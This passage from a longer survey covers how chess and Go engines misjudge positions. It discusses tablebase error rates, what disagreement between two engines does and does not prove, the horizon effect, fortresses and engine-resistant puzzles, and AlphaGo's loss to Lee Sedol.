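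Some of the mistakes would surprise a human player. In endgames with a king, queen and rook against a king and pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions where Stockfish failed to keep a win, compared with 57.5% of those it handled correctly. Stockfish was therefore about five times as likely to go wrong when the pawn was under attack, even though capturing it usually ends all resistance. Sadmine and colleagues find similar behaviour with a bishop or knight in place of the rook, but in those endgames the pawn was under attack slightly less often in the mistakes than in the correct moves, so the attack does not seem to be the cause.

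Newer work on chess networks without search mostly measures them on puzzles. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Leela's policy network failed on 11.4% of puzzles. Choosing moves by the value network reduced that to 4.1%, and a search of 400 visits reduced it to 0.4%. The paper's own largest network, with 270 million parameters and no search, failed on 4.6%. The gap between network and search is similar to the one in endgames, but puzzles are positions selected for their striking solutions, not a complete set like the positions in an endgame tablebase.

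### From endgames to middlegames

Neither kind of test gives an error rate for ordinary middlegames. A network can get better at one kind of position while getting worse at most of the others that occur in a game, as happened in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026). Training a searchless network on puzzles raised its accuracy on new puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8%, and on the hardest ones from 60% to 68%. But its playing strength fell by 258 rating points, and it scored only about one point in five against the version from before this training.

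Four-piece endgames differ from middlegames in ways that both raise and lower the error rate. They have few legal moves, so a search of 400 visits can follow the important lines to the end, whereas in a middlegame the same search spreads over 30 or 40 moves at every step. The tablebase also includes many easy decisions, such as taking an undefended queen, but it includes positions that would never arise in a sensible game, and the network had little training on those. Nobody knows how these effects balance out. Some types of misjudgement, such as those involving fortresses that depend on locked pawn chains, need more pieces than any tablebase covers. In practice, an engine with access to a tablebase would look these endgames up, so the errors in the table above rarely change the result of a game.

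### What disagreement between two engines proves

With more than seven pieces on the board, a second engine is often the only available check. If two engines give opposite verdicts on a position, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose the first engine errs on a fraction *a* of positions and the second on a fraction *b*, and that each verdict is simply right or wrong. If the errors are independent, the engines disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens at the rate

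a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab.

Two engines that are each wrong on 1% of positions would disagree on 1.98% if their errors were independent. If engines' errors were always independent, we could estimate the error rate as about half the disagreement rate.

Both engines may also be wrong on the same positions. If their error rates are *a* and *b*, and *s* is the share of positions that both get wrong, their disagreement rate is *a* + *b* − 2*s*. For example, if each engine is wrong on 1% of positions and both are wrong on 0.9%, they disagree on only 0.2%. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would estimate each engine's error rate at 0.1%, a tenth of the real figure.

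Without an assumption about *s*, a disagreement rate *D* shows only that *a* + *b* is at least *D*, so the two engines' average error rate is at least *D*/2. Like a consistency check, this gives a lower bound but no upper bound. The formulas also assume only two possible verdicts. With three, both engines can be wrong and still disagree, for example if one evaluates a drawn position as a win for White and the other as a win for Black.

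### Stockfish against Leela

Direct counts of how often Stockfish and Leela disagree are scarce. Sadmine and colleagues must have had one, because they separated the four-piece positions in which only Stockfish erred from those in which only Leela did, but they did not publish how many were in each group. The number of positions in which exactly one engine erred must still lie between the difference and the sum of the two engines' error counts.

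| Endgame and true value | Stockfish wrong | Leela wrong | Exactly one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook, won | 1.63% | 0.23% | 1.4–1.9% |
| Rook against pawn, won | 3.56% | 1.17% | 2.4–4.7% |
| Queen and rook against pawn, drawn | 0.54% | 3.44% | 2.9–4.0% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn, drawn | 7.50% | 3.55% | 3.9–11.1% |
| Pawn against pawn, won | 1.60% | 1.82% | 0.2–3.4% |

Across all 18.4 million endgame positions tested, the share in which exactly one engine erred was between 0.7% and 2.8%. If the engines erred independently, the share would be close to the upper end of that range.

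In won endgames with a rook on each side, the tablebase showed that Leela was right in at least 87% of the positions that only one engine got right. In drawn endgames with a queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish was right in at least 86% of such positions. So neither engine can reliably check the other, even among endgames that look fairly similar. These figures are for engines without search. Sadmine and colleagues added a search of up to 400 positions in four cases where the engines differed a lot. Both engines improved greatly and the gap between them narrowed, although Leela stayed ahead in all four.

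Results in the opening are very different. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026), a preprint about results in human games, selected 1,661 popular opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within a tenth of a pawn of equality. Leela, with 800 visits, agreed on 1,660 of them.

This agreement is weak evidence of how often the engines disagree when the position is difficult. Park counted any Leela evaluation between −0.15 and 0.15 as agreement, which allows an expected score of up to 57.5% for one side. He had also excluded every position in which Stockfish's score changed by more than half a pawn over its last three search depths, and those are the positions where one would expect a second engine to differ. The check did serve his purpose, which was to make sure that the positions were roughly equal.

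### Errors that engines share

Even if two engines had nothing in common, it would be a poor assumption that their errors are independent, because some positions are harder than others. Suppose all errors fall in a difficult 2% of positions, and each engine gets those right half the time, as if by tossing its own coin. Each engine then has an error rate of 1%, but the two disagree on only 1% of positions, rather than the 1.98% that independent errors would predict. Both are wrong on 0.5% of positions, which is fifty times the rate predicted by independence.

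Leela's endgame mistakes are an extreme example of this. The bare network errs in 0.23% of the four-piece positions. If its errors were independent of the search's errors, it would be wrong in about 0.2 of the 89 positions that the search misplays after 1,600 visits. According to Haque, it is wrong in most of them. This overlap is unsurprising because the search relies on the same network, but it shows that a closely related engine is of little use for checking another's moves.

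Stockfish is trained on positions rescored by Leela, so the two engines are less independent than their search methods suggest. Many searchless networks in turn learn from Stockfish. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses Stockfish 17 as the oracle for training its model, and describes earlier networks that reached grandmaster level by training on positions annotated by Stockfish. If Stockfish scores a fortress as a win, a network that learns its labels perfectly will do the same. Their agreement then measures how well the network has copied Stockfish, not whether the score is correct.

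Engines can also make the same error without copying each other's evaluations. Two programs that learn from self-play with similar networks will tend to miss the same rare positions in training. Several Go programs misjudge cyclic groups as KataGo does, so a player who used one of them to check another could get the same wrong answer twice.

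## The horizon effect and human play against early chess programs

Nearly every chess program of the 1960s and 1970s independently made the same kind of error because it searched only to a limited depth. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who became a computer scientist, named this the horizon effect. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) traces it to the interaction between the evaluation function and the rule that ends the search. A loss beyond the depth where the search stops, called the horizon, does not count, so a move that merely postpones the loss can score as well as one that prevents it.

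### Quiescence search

The simplest case of the horizon effect is a search that ends in the middle of an exchange. If the last move it examines is queen takes pawn, the material count rises by a pawn, even if the opponent can then take the queen with a pawn. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Quiescence Search* uses this exchange to explain the standard remedy, an extra search that continues until the position is quiet.

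The version in UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999), a university course on game programming, considers only captures. At the end of each line, the player to move can either accept the current evaluation or make a capture, and then the opponent has the same choice. The extra search needs no depth limit because captures eventually run out. With the usual values of 9 for a queen and 1 for a pawn, the search changes the evaluation in the example from +1 to −8.

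The program now has two searches, a main search that can consider any legal move and a quiescence search that leaves out quiet moves. Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), shows that this difference creates a new source of error. By changing the order of moves, a program can shift a problem from the main search into the quiescence search, which does not consider the refutation.

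### A bishop that cannot be saved

Berliner's main example is a position in which White is about to lose a bishop. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of a 1983 magazine article, gives the moves in modern notation. A black pawn on b5 attacks the bishop on a4, and if the bishop retreats to b3, Black traps it by pushing another pawn to c4. A human player sees immediately that the bishop is lost.

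Suppose the program searches three half-moves and then plays out the captures. It first tries 1.Bb3. Black replies 1...c4, White makes any third half-move, and the quiescence search finds that Black wins the bishop. The program therefore looks for a better move and finds 1.e5, which attacks a knight on f6. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material stays level. Black's better reply is to capture the pawn with 1...dxe5, and White then plays 2.Bb3.

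That is the third half-move, so the main search ends. The quiescence search finds no capture that wins the bishop, because 2...c4 is not a capture. The line appears to lose one pawn instead of a bishop, and the program plays 1.e5.

After 1...dxe5, the search reaches two half-moves further into the game and again includes the threat of ...c4. The program now chooses 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, which gives up a rook for a bishop and pushes the loss of the other bishop back beyond the horizon. With a bishop worth 3 points and a rook worth 5, White has lost 1 + 2 = 3 points through the two delays, and Black still wins the bishop, so White's total loss doubles from 3 points to 6. Berliner had seen programs repeat this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

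### Taking a gain too early

Berliner calls this the negative horizon effect. In the positive horizon effect, a program takes an advantage it could have gotten in a better form later, or one it cannot keep.

In one of his examples, White has a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop from promoting. A program searching three half-moves ahead pushes the pawn to d7 because Black must give up a knight for it. White is then ahead but faces a difficult checkmate with only a bishop and a knight. The bishop moves 1.Be5 and 2.Bd4 would have forced the pawn through without letting Black trade the knight for it. The program misses this plan because the promotion lies beyond its three-half-move horizon.

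In another example, White would like a knight on e5, but Black can drive it away at once. A program that searches five half-moves ahead exchanges pawns and rooks in the first four and puts the knight on e5 with the fifth. The search stops before Black drives the knight away, so the evaluation function gives credit for a well-placed knight, even though Black can dislodge it and the pawn exchange is permanent.

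Berliner thinks the passed-pawn error occurred because the program lacks the knowledge that an advantage may be worth more if the program waits, not because of a fault in the search. He would not fault even a search two half-moves deeper for missing the bishop manoeuvre.

### Search extensions

By 1974, some programs also searched each new best line two half-moves deeper to see whether its advantage lasted. In the bishop example, the extra search reveals 2...c4 and rules out the pawn sacrifice. Berliner objects that it works only against threats that take one move to carry out, because a threat that needs two moves can still lie beyond the new horizon.

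Other extensions depend on the kind of move. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, explains that programs usually did not count replies to check towards the depth limit, since there are few of them and they take little time to search. The Irvine course has an example in which this helps. Black's bishop is trapped, and White needs eight half-moves to bring a rook round and capture it. A program that searches eight half-moves gives up a pawn with check, because the check and the king's reply push the capture beyond the search limit. If the reply does not count, each such check pushes the capture back by only one counted half-move instead of two, though enough checks will still hide it.

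Extensions can also make a search endless, because checks, unlike captures, can continue indefinitely. The Irvine course avoids this by counting depth in fractions of a half-move. Each half-move normally uses 24 units, and an interesting one uses fewer, but never zero, so every line eventually ends.

A program could also try to recognise and discard delaying sacrifices. In *Horizon effect*, a forum discussion among engine programmers, Muller warns that some captures that look bad do win material, for example by removing a defender. Another programmer objects that the remedy stops only one type of delay, not others such as pointless checks.

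Berliner's solution was to apply the same rules in the main search and the quiescence search, and to let each line end when its tactical issues were settled. His program CAPS-II regularly searched ten half-moves deep, compared with about five for the best programs of the time. It solved many tactical problems but did not play a good complete game.

His 1973 paper also argued that the structure of the leading programs could not be extended to master level. That forecast proved wrong in 1983, when Belle, a program with special-purpose chess hardware, earned a US master rating. Marsland, who was otherwise cautious about how far computers would get, considered Belle's results perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. He still wrote that all chess programs exhibited the horizon effect, with a severity that depended on the quality of the quiescence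 search.

### Playing against the horizon

A human who understood the effect could provoke it. Friedel describes a trick against the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer in 1983. If White captures the trapped knight on h1 immediately, the computer has no reason to sacrifice anything, and Black's pawns win. Friedel instead moves his king away to f3. The computer's natural winning move, king to e5, would now let the white king return and take the knight, so the computer gives up a pawn with 1...c4 to postpone the capture. After 2.Bxc4 Ke5 3.Bg8, it gives up another with 3...b3, and the game is a draw.

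Such traps disappeared as search became faster. When Friedel republished the article in 2020, he wanted readers to try a similar position against a browser engine, but the engine won easily even with a thousandth of a second per move.

Other weaknesses lasted longer. Berliner describes an endgame in which White wins by walking the king around the side of the board into Black's position. He expected every program of the day to move the king to the most central square instead, then move it away again when there was nothing left to improve. The winning plan took more moves than the search could cover, and no single step raised the evaluation.

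Players using anti-computer strategy tried to produce positions of this kind. They blocked the centre with pawns, avoided tactical exchanges and prepared a slow attack whose effects would appear only beyond the horizon. Playing this way required discipline. In an eight-game match in 2002, the world champion Vladimir Kramnik won two early games against the program Deep Fritz with conservative play, but he later sacrificed a piece for an attack and lost, and the match ended 4–4.

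The first programs to lose to such play were not superhuman. David Levy, a Scottish international master, beat Chess 4.7, the strongest program of its day, by 3.5–1.5 in August 1978, and Cray Blitz by 4–0 in 1984, according to ChessBase. Levy was well below world championship level, so a special blind spot isn't needed to explain his wins. In 1989 he lost 0–4 to Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue.

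### Kasparov against X3D Fritz, 2003

Kasparov's match against X3D Fritz in New York in November 2003 was much closer, ending 2–2 according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus X3D Fritz 2003*. The games were slow, and each player got an extra hour at move 40.

Kasparov won the third game with White on 16 November. *(1) Kasparov,G (2830)* (Mueller, 2003) comments on it move by move. Kasparov closed the queenside with 6.c5 and 8.b5, and Fritz itself closed the centre with 10...e4. After 12.b6, White's pawns on b6, c5, d4 and e3 and Black's pawns on b7, c6, d5 and e4 blocked each other from advancing.

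After winning a pawn with 16.Nxa5, Kasparov walked his king from e1 to a1, and from move 27 he pushed his a-pawn three times in a row. Black's only real counterplay was to advance the f-pawn on the other side of the board, but Fritz never moved it. Fritz's queen left d7 on move 18, went to e6, h6 and g6, and was back on d7 at move 43.

The Fritz team resigned on move 45. ChessBase reported that Fritz's evaluation was still only about a pawn and a half in White's favour, although White was about to break through and promote a pawn. In ChessBase's sample continuation, White needs another 16 half-moves just to make the pawn unstoppable. The decisive events were too far away for the search, and the evaluation function did not detect that they were coming. The same limit causes the negative horizon effect, but this was not an example in Berliner's sense because Fritz did not sacrifice anything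 to delay the end.

Part of the problem may have been specific to Fritz. Levy thought that other programs might well have found the plan with the f-pawn, and Mueller wondered whether the programmers had discouraged Fritz from moving the pawns in front of its king. Kasparov considered the position objectively unclear, so Fritz's poor plan mattered as much as the blocked pawns.

Kasparov lost the previous game, which was also closed, to a single tactical oversight after playing the right strategy for 31 moves. ChessBase's *X3D Fritz wins game two after Kasparov blackout* (2003) describes Fritz repeatedly finding moves that the grandmasters in the audience had suggested. Kasparov had about a dozen minutes left for eight moves when he played 32...Rg7, which lost to 33.Rxe5. Levy was more critical of the program and thought Kasparov was steadily crushing it before the blunder.

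### Nakamura against Rybka, 2008

Rybka was the top engine in 2008 and clearly stronger than any human in normal play. Its team arranged matches in which grandmasters started with an advantage, such as an extra pawn.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players of very fast chess, nevertheless beat Rybka that year on the Internet Chess Club. Copeland describes the game in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* but does not mention Rybka's hardware. Each player had three minutes for the whole game, with no time added per move. Nakamura let Rybka advance its pawns until the position was completely blocked. He then gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. The extra material was useless to Rybka because rooks need open lines.

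With no captures or pawn moves, the game was heading for a draw under the fifty-move rule. Rybka avoided this by advancing a pawn, which opened the position in Nakamura's favour. He broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops for fun, and gave checkmate on move 271.

The engine probably played the pawn move because of how engines compare results. If an engine evaluates its position at +4 and a draw at 0, it will prefer a pawn move that leaves it at +2 to waiting for the draw. That is reasonable if the +2 is accurate. Here the evaluation counted rooks that could not do anything, and the search did not look far enough ahead to see the punishment and correct the error.

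Time pressure also mattered. Three minutes for 271 moves is about two thirds of a second per move, and Copeland reports that Rybka was in severe time trouble when it went wrong. The game proves that a superhuman engine could lose to this strategy in blitz, but not how often, since the win is famous for being unusual.

Draws seem to have been more common. In *More on computers and humans*, Mackenzie (2008) relays a reader's account that Nakamura sacrificed material to block the position in even faster games and drew under the fifty-move rule. The computer's online rating was 3600 and his was 3300. By the Elo formula, a player rated 300 points lower has an expected score of about 0.15 points per game, so each draw gave him more than three times his expected score.

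### Why the strategy stopped working

In slow games, the strategy had largely failed before Nakamura's win. In late 2006, Kramnik lost a six-game match to Deep Fritz in which each side had two hours for the first 40 moves. No major match between a human and an engine has been played on equal terms since. In 2014, the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky wrote that even Magnus Carlsen would have no chance in a short match against a top engine on decent hardware (*Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*).

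Faster computers and better pruning moved the horizon further away, so attacks had to be slower to stay hidden. Developers also worked on the weakness directly. In ChessBase's *the milov vs rybka handicap match*, a member of the Rybka team writes that Rybka 3 handled blocked positions much better than earlier versions, especially with a high "contempt" setting, which makes an engine value draws less. The setting is risky, because Rybka lost to Nakamura through its reluctance to accept a draw. According to the same report, Rybka still tended to block the position when it was behind in material.

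Playing for a draw was more realistic than playing for a win. Rybka 3 drew a game without a handicap in that match, after White chose the Exchange Slav, a quiet and symmetrical opening. If chess is a draw with perfect play, a human who reaches a simple, level position can in principle hold it against any engine. To win from a blocked position, the human needs the engine to misjudge the position and then open it at the wrong moment. Engines still make the first of these mistakes in fortresses, which are positions a defender can hold despite being far behind in material.

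## Fortresses and puzzles that chess engines misjudge

A fortress often contains nothing for the engine to overlook. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) includes a simple example among its test positions. White has a king on b5, a bishop on f7 and pawns on e4, f5 and g6. Black has a king on f8 and pawns on e5, f6 and g7. White is a bishop ahead, but the position is a draw.

Every pawn is blocked by an enemy pawn, so White can only make progress by capturing one. White's bishop moves on light squares, so it can never attack the three black pawns, which all stand on dark squares. The white king can't take them either, because the g7 pawn protects f6, the f6 pawn protects e5, and the black king stays close enough to protect g7. Black moves the king between f8 and e7. If White brings the king to e6 to stop this, Black has no legal move and the game is drawn by stalemate.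 Extra light-squared bishops don't help, and a variant in which White has nine of them is still a draw.

Suppose an engine counts a bishop as 3 points and evaluates the position at +3. White cannot win material or be forced to lose any, so the best line ends at +3 whether the search stops after 10 half-moves or 40. Only the fifty-move rule would change the evaluation, and it takes effect after 100 half-moves.

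Unlike the horizon effect, this error doesn't come from missing an event that a deeper search could find. One contributor to *Penrose Puzzle*, a thread on the engine programmers' forum TalkChess, calls alpha-beta search "completely powerless" when nothing interesting can happen.

### Evaluations that stop rising

Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, test for fortresses by tracking how an engine's evaluation changes with search depth. In a won position, the evaluation normally rises as the search gets deeper, because the search reaches more of the progress towards the win. If the evaluation is high but stops rising beyond some depth, and several moves get nearly the same score, the position may be a fortress.

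In the paper's main example, White can capture Black's queen with a knight, and all the leading programs of the time did. Black recaptures, then gives up a pawn to lock the position. White is left with a queen against a bishop and cannot win. Rybka's evaluation of White's advantage stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 at every search depth from 2 to 20 half-moves. Taking the queen was a mistake, because White could have won by bringing the king and knight round to attack a pawn on a5 instead.

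Guid and Bratko then tested Rybka and Houdini 1.5a on twelve positions that the chess trainer Mark Dvoretsky had identified as fortresses in his endgame manual. In all twelve, both engines' evaluations levelled off, apart from slight oscillations in Houdini's.

The experiment had no comparison group of won positions, so it does not show how often the method mistakes a won position for a fortress. Two other examples in the paper suggest that this can happen. In one, the evaluations of the top moves stay flat up to depth 20, but White can break through by sacrificing two pawns, starting with g4. With its normal settings, Rybka did not choose g4 even at depth 30. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, g4 ranked first at depth 17, after its score had risen steadily at shallow depths. They therefore recommend scoring all legal moves whenever the evaluation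 stays flat, and looking more closely at any move whose score keeps rising, even if it is still low.

The other example is king and rook against king, which is a basic win. At depth 4 and above, an older version of Rybka scored every won position in this endgame at 4.92 unless its search found a checkmate. The flat-evaluation test would have flagged these positions as fortresses. With identical scores, Rybka couldn't distinguish the moves that made progress, and at depth 10 it failed to win 19 of 100 games. At depth 2, where the scores varied, it won every game.

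### The Penrose position

In 2017, the newly founded Penrose Institute published a position by the mathematician Roger Penrose that was supposed to defeat computers but be solvable by an average player. White has only a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns.

Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns are packed together on the left side of the board and cannot move. Only Black's three bishops can move. They are all on dark squares and White's pawns are on light squares, so the bishops cannot capture a pawn or attack White's king if it stays on light squares. White draws by moving the king around and never capturing a rook or advancing the c6 pawn, since either would free Black's pieces.

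ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reports that Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead. Houdini 5.01 put Black 24.91 ahead after searching to depth 34. The Penrose Institute claimed that the three bishops create more possibilities than all the computers on Earth could search. That is true of a naive search, but a contributor to the TalkChess thread points out that the position is effectively three bishops against a king. A program that detected this could build the tablebase in about a tenth of a second.

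Whether an engine recognises the draw can depend on the number of bishops. Fritz 13 found the draw within seconds after ChessBase removed two of them, but removing only one was not enough. Zahavy and colleagues found that a web version of Stockfish likewise recognised the draw against one bishop but not against two.

The wrong evaluation does no harm here, because an engine playing White will still move its king back and forth and draw. Dann Corbit makes this point in the TalkChess thread. ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* agrees, so it prefers a different study, in which White is far behind and must sacrifice a bishop with 1.Ba4+. White then pushes its pawns one by one, mostly with check, until the whole board is locked. According to ChessBase, engines choose another first move and lose.

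### Plaskett's puzzle

Some puzzles are difficult for the opposite reason, because the engine neglects the line that leads to a forced win. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, tested Stockfish 14 and Leela on Plaskett's puzzle, a study by the Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen. It is named after the grandmaster James Plaskett, who showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Several top grandmasters failed to solve it before the former world champion Mikhail Tal did.

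White could promote the d7 pawn immediately, but the solution first gives up the knight with 1.Nf6+ Kg7 2.Nh5+ Kg6 3.Bc2+ Kxh5 and then promotes with 4.d8=Q. In the original version, Black can escape checkmate, though White still wins. Moving a black knight from g5 to h8 corrects this, and White then mates in 15 moves.

On the original puzzle, Stockfish reached depth 30 after 77 seconds on an ordinary Intel i5 processor. The winning move, 1.Nf6+, was not among its top five, and it evaluated White as 2.84 pawns behind. At depth 39, after 18 minutes, it scored 1.Nf6+ at +3.99 and the next-best move at −3.16. On the corrected puzzle, it found the checkmate after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions in 24 minutes. Maharaj and colleagues attribute the delay to Stockfish's search reductions. The bishop check on move 3 loses material, so Stockfish probably places it late in the move order and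 searches it less deeply.

Leela did not solve the corrected puzzle in 60 million visits. It scored the winning move at −5.60 pawns and spent 92.5% of its visits on a different move, 1.Nxe3. The researchers estimated from the hardware used in an engine tournament that Leela had about 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish.

Once given the move 1.Nf6+, Leela found the checkmate after 5.5 million visits, compared with about 500 million positions for Stockfish. In the failed search, Leela had spent 7.4% of its visits, or about 4.4 million, on this move. It may therefore have been fairly close to the solution, since at the same share about 75 million visits in total would have been enough. One puzzle can't show which engine is better at studies in general.

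### A team of AlphaZero players

Zahavy and colleagues tried to reduce such failures by training a group of players with different styles. All the players share one neural network, which receives the player's number as an extra input. The largest version has ten players. Player 0 is rewarded only for results, and the others also for playing differently. Their reward is

r = (1 − λ)r_d + λr_e,

where r_e is the result of the game, r_d is a diversity reward and λ sets the balance between them. To calculate r_d, the program records how often each player has each type of piece on each square, and finds the other player whose averages are most similar. If *D* is the distance between the two players' averages and ℓ₀ is the desired distance, the diversity reward is proportional to

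1 − (*D*/ℓ₀)³.

This factor is positive when two players are too similar, and rewards positions typical of one but not the other. If the players become too different, it turns negative and makes them more similar, which keeps them from adopting absurd styles just to be different.

To solve a puzzle, each player searches the position separately, and the program then chooses one player's move without knowing the solution. Of the players whose ratings for their own best moves are close to the highest, it picks the one with the lowest rating. This is meant to avoid choosing a player that merely overrates its move.

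The table shows the share of puzzles solved with 100 million visits per search. "Any player" includes every puzzle that at least one of the ten players solved. Stockfish 15 had 20 minutes per move.

| Puzzle set | Puzzles | One AlphaZero | Team's chosen player | Any player | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge (composed puzzles) | 15 | 30.0% | 42.2% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Penrose (fortresses and related positions) | 53 | 45.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
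| Hard Talkchess | 200 | 66.0% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Lichess | 560 | 93.7% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Strategic Test Suite | 1,088 | 97.0% | 97.2% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

The team's clearest gain was on the Hard Talkchess set, where it solved about 23 more puzzles than AlphaZero. On the Challenge set, the difference was only about two puzzles, and player 0 alone matched the team's score. On the Penrose set, which tests whether the evaluation is close to the true value, the team scored slightly below player 0. The results come from a single training run of each system.

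The team ran ten searches for every one by AlphaZero, so the comparison was uneven. To control for this, Zahavy and colleagues took a smaller version of the team and gave its best player several attempts at the Lichess puzzles, with different random seeds. The diverse team still solved more puzzles than that player, so the extra attempts alone do not explain the gain.

### Why AlphaZero misjudges these positions

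Another experiment in the same paper helps explain the failures. Zahavy and colleagues let AlphaZero start half of its training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions. Its score on the Penrose set rose from 3.64% to 96.23%, and on the Challenge set from 11.76% to 76.47%.

The starting figures are unreliable. Elsewhere in the paper, AlphaZero scores 40.88% on the Penrose set with the same number of visits, perhaps because the researchers used two different tolerances for a correct evaluation. The 11.76% score equals 2 out of 17, but the Challenge set is supposed to have 15 puzzles. The improvement is still large by either figure.

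The network can therefore learn to evaluate fortresses correctly, but it generalizes poorly to kinds it hasn't trained on. When AlphaZero trained on 36 randomly chosen positions from the Penrose set, it solved 88.24% of the other 17, most of which were variations on positions it had seen. When it instead trained without the original Penrose position and all its variations, it solved only 11.76% of those held-out positions.

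### Newer engines and puzzles

Stockfish's developers write that version 18, released in early 2026, evaluates fortresses "significantly better" than earlier versions. They attribute this to search improvements, including one that adjusts evaluations based on patterns found during the search. They give no figures, and the announcement of version 19 does not mention fortresses, so it is unclear how current versions would do on the Penrose position.

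Neural networks may handle some fortresses better than minimax engines do. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a position in which its network finds the only drawing move and evaluates the position as a draw, while top minimax engines miss the idea. But this is one example, chosen to illustrate the network's strengths.

Researchers can also generate difficult puzzles automatically. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) presents several positions, produced with reinforcement learning, in which Stockfish often needs a long search to find the best line. The paper suggests this is because the many pieces on the board create a large search tree. These puzzles are more like Plaskett's than Penrose's, since Stockfish can solve them given enough time.

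### Do such positions matter in real games?

One objection is that people composed many of these positions specifically to fool computers. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge this and add that AlphaZero is unlikely to have seen similar positions in self-play. Some of their positions could not arise in a legal game because they contain too many bishops.

Fortresses occur in real games. In January 2019, the grandmaster Sam Shankland resigned in a position that was a fortress. Less than a week later, the same fortress appeared in another game, according to Chess.com's *How To Build A Chess Fortress*. The simplest types are no problem for an engine with a tablebase. In *The fortress*, Rogozenco teaches two with only five pieces on the board, in which one side is a bishop ahead. Locked positions with more pieces are harder, and an engine can lose a game by misjudging them, as Rybka did against Nakamura.

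Developers have little reason to fix the problem if doing so weakens the engine elsewhere. In *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant argues that fortress detection has not been worth the added complexity. Another replies that fortresses are a symptom of a deeper flaw, because engines evaluate positions piece by piece rather than as a whole.

Crystal, a version of Stockfish with fortress detection and less aggressive pruning, solved more of the Penrose set than Stockfish 15 in tests by Zahavy and colleagues, but its lead shrank with more thinking time. With two minutes per move, Crystal solved 54.5% of the positions and Stockfish solved 42.3%. With 20 minutes, they solved 58.5% and 56.6%.

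## AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol after move 78

Full-size Go has no tablebase, so the clearest sign of an engine's error is often a lost game. AlphaGo lost the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol on 13 March 2016, after winning the first three. It played Black and resigned after 180 moves.

The 2016 version of AlphaGo differed from AlphaZero in two relevant ways besides having separate policy and value networks. DeepMind first trained the policy network on about 30 million moves played by strong amateurs on an online Go server, then used self-play. To evaluate a new position, the search combined the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game that a much simpler policy played to the end.

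### The wedge at L11

Lee took territory in the corners and along the edges, let AlphaGo build up a large area at the top and in the centre, and then invaded it. Chris Garlock of the American Go E-Journal reported that Michael Redmond, a professional who commentated on the match in English, said Lee had been trying this strategy without success since game two. By move 77, the strategy seemed to be failing again. Several of Lee's white stones were stranded in AlphaGo's area, and commentators had begun to think Lee's position was lost.

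Go players name each point on the board by a letter for its column and a number for its row, counted from the bottom. Black had stones at K11 and M11. With move 78, Lee, playing White, placed a stone between them at L11, a move called a wedge. It threatened to cut through the stones surrounding his centre group and let the group escape.

AlphaGo replied at K10, which supports the stone at K11 but does not attack the wedge. Lee continued with M10 and K12. AlphaGo captured the wedge stone at move 91, but this did not repair its position. The website Go Game Guru, where professionals analysed the match, put Lee ahead from move 92. By the end, Lee was under heavy time pressure. The American Go E-Journal (2016) reports that he spent nearly two hours in his last overtime period, with a minute for each move.

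### Whether the wedge should have worked

The Chinese professional Gu Li called move 78 divine, but several other professionals concluded that it fails against the best reply. On the day of the game, an amateur asked a Go forum what White could have done if Black had replied at L10 (apetresc, 2016, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*). L10 is directly below move 78, and a black stone there leaves the white stone with a single liberty.

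The answers cite analysis by professionals. Kim Myungwan, on the American broadcast, and Zhang Dongyue, in a Chinese analysis, saw nothing good for White after L10. Cho Hyeyeon also thought the wedge did not work. An Younggil gave a full line: Black L10, White J11, Black J10, White G11, Black F10, White K12, Black G10. The last move is critical because it guards against a cut at H14.

Gu Li and Ke Jie, another top Chinese player, were rumoured to have found good variations for White. Solomon, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, checked their video commentaries and found that neither had looked at L10. According to another poster, An himself had missed L10 while watching the game, so the refutation was hard to see even for a professional.

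The margin is less certain. In one variation from the thread, Black answers correctly, but White still reduces Black's area at the top by about ten points, gains about fifteen on the right and can play on. Lee was not sure of the move either. According to a translation in the thread, he said he had found no other move, had feared he would lose again, and was puzzled by all the praise.

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a short note on a Go review site, reports that the site's KataGo engine, which is newer than AlphaGo, would have kept a comfortable lead after move 78. The note gives no figures or visit count, so it only mildly supports the professionals' view.

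AlphaGo made an error whichever side is right about L10. An opponent's move can never worsen the true value of a player's position, because that value already assumes the opponent's best move. If L10 wins for Black, the position after move 78 was still won and AlphaGo made the losing mistake later. If no reply wins, Black's position was already lost before Lee played the wedge, and AlphaGo's evaluation that it was ahead was wrong at that point. The professional analysis favours the first explanation.

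### AlphaGo's estimates from move 79 to move 87

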